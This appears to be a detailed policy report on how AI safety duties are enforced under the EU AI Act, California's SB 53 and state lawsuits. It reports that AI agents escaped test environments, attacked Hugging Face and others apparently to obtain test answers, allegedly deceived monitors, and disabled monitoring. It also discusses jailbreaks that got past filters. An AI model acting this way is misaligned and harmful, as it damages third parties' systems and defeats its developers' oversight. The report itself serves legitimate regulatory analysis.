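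King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They found that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

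This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of AI pledges, because it compares members with non-members and measures pollution rather than paperwork. One explanation is that poor performers joined for the reputation and found that nobody required them to improve.

But the same two researchers found in a separate study that Responsible Care plants had far fewer accidents. Self-interest may explain the difference, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary rules should work best against failures that hurt the provider, such as the theft of a model, and worst against misuse that hurts strangers.

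### Persuasion with a sanction behind it

Policymakers can respond to this evidence in ways other than heavier penalties. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call planning duties like those in the EU's Code and SB 53 "management-based regulation". They argue that such rules suit industries where companies differ widely and a regulator can't easily measure the result, a description that fits advanced AI well.

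A duty to plan can have some effect even if the law doesn't force a company to carry out the plan. Some American states require factories to analyse how they could use fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than others did, although the effect faded after about six years. Managers who have to study a problem sometimes find that it is cheap to fix. Once they have made the cheap improvements, the duty has less effect, and the company needs another reason to continue.

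In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose giving companies a reason to comply by arranging a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion are at the bottom, where the regulator deals with most cases. Above them, in order, are warnings, fines, criminal penalties, and the power to suspend or close a business. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it improves.

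Suppose an official asks Larkfield to test its filters against a newly published attack. If she has no further powers, the managers can ignore the request and release the model. If she can order the test, fine the company for refusing and finally have the model withdrawn, they have a good reason to agree when she first asks. She may never need the stronger powers, but the managers must believe that she would use them. In Japan, the law has no penalties, so under it she could only advise the company and then publicise the case.

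Starting with persuasion also helps the regulator. A company that made an honest mistake will usually fix it sooner if the first contact is a conversation between engineers rather than a letter to its lawyers. Talking also takes fewer resources, which matters to an office with few staff.

The EU's rules for AI models partly follow this pattern. Christoph explains that the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding changes, and that the Commission can make what the provider offers in that dialogue legally binding. The EU had similar powers over large online platforms. Christoph argues that the platforms began taking their duties more seriously once the Commission opened investigations, even though it imposed no fines in the first year, but the article doesn't measure that change. Providers also published more AI training summaries around August 2026, when the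 Commission gained its power to fine them, which is consistent with the theory.

### The case for soft rules

Supporters of voluntary rules can point to the laws that grew out of them. A few companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and others promised to do so in Seoul. The Seoul signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and decide in advance what to do if a model reached them. By the end of 2025, both the EU's Code and California's SB 53 relied on safety frameworks. Without the earlier voluntary efforts, legislators would have had much less to work with.

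The frameworks also affected what companies did and told the public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. They could make these announcements only because they had set thresholds. When the first announcements came out, no law in California or the EU yet required them.

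This objection is largely right, but it supports soft rules as a first stage, not as a substitute for binding ones. However, a law that builds on what companies already do can end up with their low standards, and the median framework scored 18%.

There is also good evidence that early laws can lock in poor methods. New York City's law relies on one statistic, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly. Gerchick et al. note that some auditors who have conducted these audits don't consider them full evaluations. A law passed in 2024 that fixed a token budget for AI tests would probably have held up even less well.

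That weakness doesn't justify letting a company skip testing or misstate the results without penalty, because both remain violations even when testing methods change.

The fear that penalties encourage box-ticking is harder to support. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold below which American officials traditionally suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Strict enforcement is very unlikely to explain the pattern, because the city rarely looked for violations.

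Vague duties encourage box-ticking under voluntary rules too, not just under rules backed by fines. One promise companies made to the White House was to set up or join a forum for sharing information. All sixteen companies got credit because they belonged to the same government-backed consortium, but Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

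The most serious objection is that penalties may discourage companies from looking for problems. An employer that publishes a bias audit in New York gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. *Null Compliance* calls this a strong incentive for "deliberate ignorance". The low number of published audits fits that explanation, but it also fits simpler ones, such as employers not knowing about the law.

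The same could happen with AI models. Suppose Larkfield suspects that its model can do something dangerous. If it doesn't investigate, the chance of a $300 million fine is 5%, so the expected penalty is $15 million. A proper test would leave records that raise the chance to 25% and the expected penalty to $75 million. A company that planned to release the model anyway would therefore reduce its expected penalty by $60 million by not running the test.

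Larkfield's incentive to test depends on what the regulator punishes. If the regulator fines the company for a bad result, Larkfield has a reason not to test. If it fines the company for failing to test, or for hiding what it found, Larkfield is safer running the test and reporting the result. Larkfield could still choose a test too weak to find anything, and the regulator would need enough expertise to notice.

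## How does the European Commission enforce the duties?

The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models directly through its AI Office, whose job includes noticing weak tests. National authorities handle most other AI products. Christoph considers this arrangement an advantage over the EU's data protection law, which regulators in 27 countries have enforced slowly and inconsistently.

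### A year of duties without sanctions

Providers had to meet their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't compel a company to answer questions, give access to a model or pay a fine until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". According to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, providers sent the Office information and discussed with its staff how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the approach as "very cooperative".

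The Office depended on companies' goodwill for anything sensitive. In May 2026, the Commission was discussing access to models with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had volunteered access, but the talks with Anthropic hadn't gone far enough for the Commission's spokesperson to predict the outcome, according to a report carried by the American radio station KFGO. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the EU hadn't decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's access, so the companies weren't the only cause of delay. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported.

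Some companies didn't respond to the informal approach at all. Euractiv reported that the recipients of the Commission's first formal requests, sent in August 2026, included developers that had published no training summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. It is harder to tell what the dialogues achieved on safety, because the Commission reveals little about them.

### From a question to a fine

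The Commission now has four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | No earlier step |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | Consultation of the AI Board, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or new safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Signs of a violation or a serious systemic risk |
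| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A finding of intent or negligence, after hearing the provider |

Suppose researchers publish a jailbreak in January 2028 that gets past both of Larkfield 2's filters. The AI Office can ask Larkfield for its test records and anything it knows about misuse. If the records don't show whether the safeguards still work, the Office can test the model. If its testers bypass the safeguards in 30% of attempts, the Office can require Larkfield to add safeguards, limit who may use the hacking tools or take the model off the EU market.

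Larkfield might offer to repair the filters within two weeks. The Commission could make that promise binding and declare that no further action was needed. If Larkfield then broke the promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in sequence. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a required measure. Breaking the rules is enough on its own, whether or not the Office has tested the model.

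The official text applies the 3% maximum to all four grounds, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower maximum would give a company with damaging information a reason to withhold it and accept the smaller fine. Under the official text, Larkfield would risk as large a fine for withholding its test records as for the failure they might reveal.

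In practice, a provider that ignores a first request probably gets a second chance to answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 itself doesn't distinguish between first and second requests.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It must also consider commitments made under the Code, so signing the Code could reduce a provider's fine. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

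### What inspectors may see

The Act mentions access through an API (the connection through which other programs use a model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission demand the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

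With access to a model's parameters, testers could train it to stop refusing requests and see what it can then do. Outside customers who use the model through an API usually can't do this.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the connection. If Larkfield answered only ten queries an hour, a test of 200 simulated attacks with 500 queries each would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year. The regulation forbids technical limits that materially hinder an evaluation.

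Another provision lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. With those logs, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to handle them, or prepare its defence before the Commission had finished. However, switching off logging doesn't prevent the model itself from detecting a test, and a provider without logs might not notice if somebody stole an inspector's password.

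The Commission can hire experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them or appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. It must check whether candidates share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, though the regulation doesn't automatically exclude candidates who have had one. These checks could complicate hiring, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often learned it by working for the companies that make them, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very thin.

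A provider can object to an expert. The Commission may end the expert's appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, a standard few objections will meet.

### Urgent cases and slow ones

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence, on first examination, points to a violation.

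This is the closest the EU comes to stopping a launch, but it would be hard to use in time. Because the full Model Report can arrive after release, the Office would often have to act on an interim report, a tip or its own earlier questions. A provider whose launch was blocked might also go to court. Article 101 allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" by regulation, and a ban on release arguably goes beyond procedure.

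Ordinary cases move more slowly. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but not the authorities' confidential and internal papers.

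The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. If the violation continues, the five years start when it ends. Any investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts them. Suppose Larkfield stops monitoring its model for misuse on 1 March 2028 and resumes on 1 March 2029. The Commission would have until 1 March 2034 to impose a fine. If it sent a request on 1 June 2032, it would have until 1 June 2037. Further requests could not extend the period beyond 1 March 2039, except that time spent in court doesn't count. After imposing a fine, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

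These periods keep the Commission from running out of time, but they do little to deter companies. It could impose a fine long after a company has earned its money from the model and replaced it.

### How the Office learns of a problem

The Commission opened three reporting channels when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). People who work with a provider can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, which the Code's drafters had asked for a year earlier. Companies that build products on a model can report its provider through a second channel. Anyone can use the third, a complaint tool, but the Commission describes it as covering AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. A member of the public who distrusts a provider's risk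 assessment may therefore have to complain about the product.

The Scientific Panel can also send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Such an alert is one of the main reasons for an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reported the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, how well people can monitor new models, and AI that helps build its successors.

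During an investigation, the Commission can interview a company's staff as well as read its documents, according to McNeil's Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Investigators could learn more from an engineer's account of why the company skipped a test than from a polished Model Report.

### The first requests

Press accounts date the first use of the new powers between 24 August and 1 September 2026, but they describe the same requests. According to Mätzler, the Office sent them on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed them to Euractiv two days later. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States,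 Europe and Asia had received requests. The 1 September date comes from The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, which covers the Commission's public confirmation that day.

Probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer the Commission's questions about safety. According to Euractiv's interview, the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, but the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out providers with whom it had already been in very close dialogue. The Commission hasn't published a list of the companies that were asked about safety.

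The safety questions covered:

- digital and physical protection against theft of the model, by people or by an AI
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety advice from outsiders
- how the company monitors the use of a model after release

These questions follow the Code closely. They also cover practices that a company can describe flatteringly in its Model Report, such as outside evaluation. The Office could check the company's answer about outside evaluation by asking the evaluators.

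In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

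The Commission then asked the two companies more specific questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk covered these questions in late November, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the questions about the breaches to October. The accounts overlap so much that they probably describe the same follow-up.

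### Has the Commission opened a case?

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Some headlines had already announced an "investigation" in October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the matter as the first test of the law.

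Only formal proceedings can end in a fine. The Commission has opened none against either company, so neither has had to answer a formal accusation. The Office may still be active, because the Commission can request information, test a model or demand safeguards without opening proceedings.

The Commission's public language has been tougher than its actions. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in public over specific incidents.

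A case against the two companies would raise the difficult question of whether the Act applies, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that it did, but Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

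Timing is also a problem because the companies disclosed both incidents before the Commission could fine anyone. The new regulation sets a five-year limit but doesn't specify whether the Commission can punish conduct from before 2 August 2026, and the companies would surely argue that it can't.

The Commission could avoid much of both problems by building its case on what the companies have done since. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 55 requires them to keep assessing the risks of those models. If a company learned in July that its models could escape a test environment but had not updated its risk assessment by September, the Commission would have a stronger case than it would over the escape itself. It would get the evidence from its follow-up questions about changed practices.

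### What holds the Office back

Staffing is the most obvious constraint on enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. Soares adds that the Commission had only proposed another 38 posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, whereas McNeil's report suggests that those staff were already joining.

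The Code's chairs had called for many more staff, and the nonprofit Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Office will have 110 people if it gets all 38 new posts and assigns them, along with both existing teams, to this work. Even that figure overstates the staff available, because the Office must also enforce the rules on labelling and banned practices for some AI products.

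A small staff can still do a lot if it concentrates on a few companies. The chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, so a safety team of 38 would have between two and seven people for each. That is enough to read a Model Report closely, but probably not to run a demanding evaluation of several models at once, especially if new ones appear every few weeks.

The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their summer incidents before going public, according to a report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. The Office might not have learned of the incidents if the companies had stayed silent. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They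 want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to check test results by running its own evaluation, so it mainly lacks people and equipment.

The Office's power to examine a model is least certain when a company uses the model only internally. The Office should at least know from the provider's notification that such a model is coming. But the Model Report isn't due until release, and a company could cite the research exemption if the Office asked for access earlier. If the lawyers are right that the exemption applies, the Office would have to wait until release to examine a model that may already have caused harm.

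A smaller gap is that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. Most of the leading companies' models from that time are already obsolete, and the gap will close on its own.

Political pressure is harder to measure. Most of the companies the Office would want to investigate first are American. When the EU announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The maximum AI Act fine for Google's parent company would be more than ten times as large. So far, the pressure hasn't stopped the EU from fining American companies under its other digital laws, and nothing published shows that it has delayed an AI case. It might still affect a decision on whether to settle for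 binding promises.

### Talk first, or act early?

The Commission calls its dialogues "a first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This approach saves staff time, and it may also encourage companies to report problems sooner because the AI Office doesn't treat every disclosure as evidence for a fine.

Critics answer that companies will learn to ignore a regulator's powers if it is slow to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise an open letter on the subject, told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". She wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The letter's signatories want the Commission to use the full range of its powers, including fines and removal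 from the market.

The evidence so far favours using both dialogue and formal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission voluntarily, which supports the case for dialogue. But the documents they volunteered were inadequate, and other companies had ignored informal questions for months, so the formal requests were necessary and, for some companies, overdue. Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027. If the Commission opens proceedings by then, it will have acted early by EU enforcement standards, even if a decision takes years.

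A dialogue has another drawback when the rules are as open-ended as Article 55. If the Office persuades Larkfield in private that its safety margin is too small, only Larkfield learns what margin would be acceptable. Every provider would learn this from a published decision, even if the Commission closed the case without a fine.

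## How are the duties enforced in the United States?

In the United States, enforcement mostly happens in court, so it is more visible to the public than the AI Office's dialogues. No federal statute imposes duties like those in SB 53. Unlike the European Commission, no official can test a model or order it off the market under SB 53. California's Attorney General has to find a violation, sue the company and persuade a judge.

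In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company. The state based its case on two much older laws.

### Who can act under SB 53

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a company violates the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. The Attorney General must bring a civil action, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.15). District attorneys, businesses harmed by the company's model, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, cannot seek the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation under a separate part of the law.

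The clause doesn't mention injunctions. If a company published a framework with no thresholds, the Attorney General could ask for money but would have no express power under the clause to make the company write a better one.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how the Attorney General is using this power. Fortune reported that when the Midas Project made the first of its allegations against OpenAI in February 2026, the state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often refuse to comment, but outsiders then can't tell whether the department has rejected a complaint or is still working on it. The office does at least plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Hirst and Hossain.

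### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money.

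An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The order also hasn't stopped Illinois and New York from going ahead with their own laws. Congress could still override these state laws through one of the AI bills it is considering.

The effect of any federal override would depend heavily on its wording. The House's 2025 version largely spared general laws that treat AI like any other technology. With a similar exception, California could lose SB 53 but keep both of the laws it is using against OpenAI.

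### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models. The models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company, according to the California broadcaster KQED. But agents running on them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications.

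Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It then announced that it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI disclosed its role the following week, on 21 July. It said it learned of the attack only because Hugging Face told it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, as Constantin reported.

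### Why SB 53 apparently didn't require a report

Constantin cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 mostly support this claim.

| What a developer must report | What is known about July |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury | No report of stolen parameters or of anyone hurt |
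| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Five datasets accessed, which is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no report of anyone hurt |
| Deception of the developer to get around controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The requirement of physical injury excludes most cyberattacks, which usually result in lost data or money. A model could break into hundreds of companies without causing a reportable loss of control, as long as nobody was physically injured.

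The rule on deception is the only one that might have applied. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company could answer that the agents got past weak controls without deceiving anyone. It could also argue that the attack didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, although that is harder to argue after hundreds of agents attacked a real company for two days without OpenAI noticing.

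OpenAI has asked the legislature to close part of this gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and requiring developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that vandalised a public website, because nothing there is confidential. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be true, but it is a weak argument against a reporting duty that would also apply to OpenAI.

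### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

The first officials to respond came from states with no frontier AI law. On 3 August, Iowa's Attorney General announced that she and her counterparts in a 15-state coalition were demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

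California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena on the 30th. He could do this without SB 53 because California's attorneys general have long had the power to demand documents before suing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave him very little information. It says the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents in general terms. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27.

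No court has tested any of this, and the gap between 80 and 27 could have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI leaving out minor incidents or grouping several under one heading. No one outside the company can tell without the details, so the alleged refusal matters more than the number.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the RubyGems software repository and Australian government websites. In another alleged incident, agents obtained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords. California also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some of these agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

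### What the state accuses OpenAI of

Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC (the for-profit company) and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A reader's summary of the claims, *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), also lists none under SB 53.

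The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Vinyas, the state uses all three words:

- **Unlawful:** OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is illegal under another statute.
- **Fraudulent:** OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, and its agents used deception to get into other people's systems.
- **Unfair:** OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

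The unfairness claim is the most ambitious because it comes close to imposing a duty that the legislature left out of SB 53. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, a company could break the law by having inadequate safeguards, even if it followed its own framework.

SB 53 would not block a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law over testing a model in an insecure environment. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that judges can't use that law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that California has already decided how to regulate these models, but SB 53 merely doesn't forbid such testing, which isn't enough under *Cel-Tech* to block a claim.

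The state could perhaps also have used SB 53, whose ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk carries penalties 400 times as large as those under the Unfair Competition Law. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI would surely dispute that its assurances about test environments concerned *catastrophic* risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company believed it.

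*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework. A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework would have had another problem, because the Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy, not the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53. Failing to follow it therefore isn't necessarily a violation of that law.

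A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. California argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed other people's use of their property, and that the company's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected device.

### What the court could order

The state wants an injunction against the practices it calls unfair, and an order that OpenAI "abate" the nuisance, meaning remove its causes. Vinyas finds these requests somewhat underspecified. A judge could turn them into precise instructions, such as to test dangerous models only on computers with no route to the internet, or to have outsiders inspect the test environment first. SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for such orders.

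The state also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That amount would be negligible for OpenAI. But a judge may also count each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a violation, which can make the total very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at only $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californian subscribers and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million for each defendant.

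The complaint also seeks restitution and the profits from the alleged violations. These could exceed the penalties but would be hard to calculate. An experimental model earns nothing during testing, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's profits to what the company told customers about safety, or to later products that benefited from the tests.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. Xinhua reports that the new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively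 with the Attorney General's office. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoena.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own, but it isn't a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people. If the problem was as widely known as Pusateri suggests, the state could also argue that the attack was foreseeable.

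The repairs may help OpenAI more, because a court is less likely to issue an injunction against a practice that has ended. The court's decision could depend largely on whether the new safeguards work. According to Boone, Bonta points out that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Other states and private plaintiffs

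Most of the other state suits arose from harm to chatbot users. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the complaint contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. At least eight more states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

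Vinyas compared California's suit with those of the other states. Most of the others treat the escaped agents as something OpenAI hid from its customers, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims. Some of the other states ask for more specific orders than California does, ranging from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on developing or evaluating new models until a third party has verified the safeguards. Such a halt would be a far stricter duty than any in SB 53.

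Florida also relies on product liability. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* describes two counts of strict liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product for this purpose.

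Private plaintiffs make similar arguments. Allan Brooks, who lives in Ontario, seeks damages and a court order requiring reasonable safeguards over what he calls "design-based harms" from ChatGPT (Brooks, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). Under one test that California courts use, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Thorough safety tests would make that much easier for a provider to prove, so product liability can encourage safety assurance without requiring it. But product liability would do little to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI never sold the experimental models that attacked it.

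Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, are targeting the whole industry with one lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before California's suit, argues that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no realistic plan to control their models and "must be stopped". Much of the evidence is statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover.

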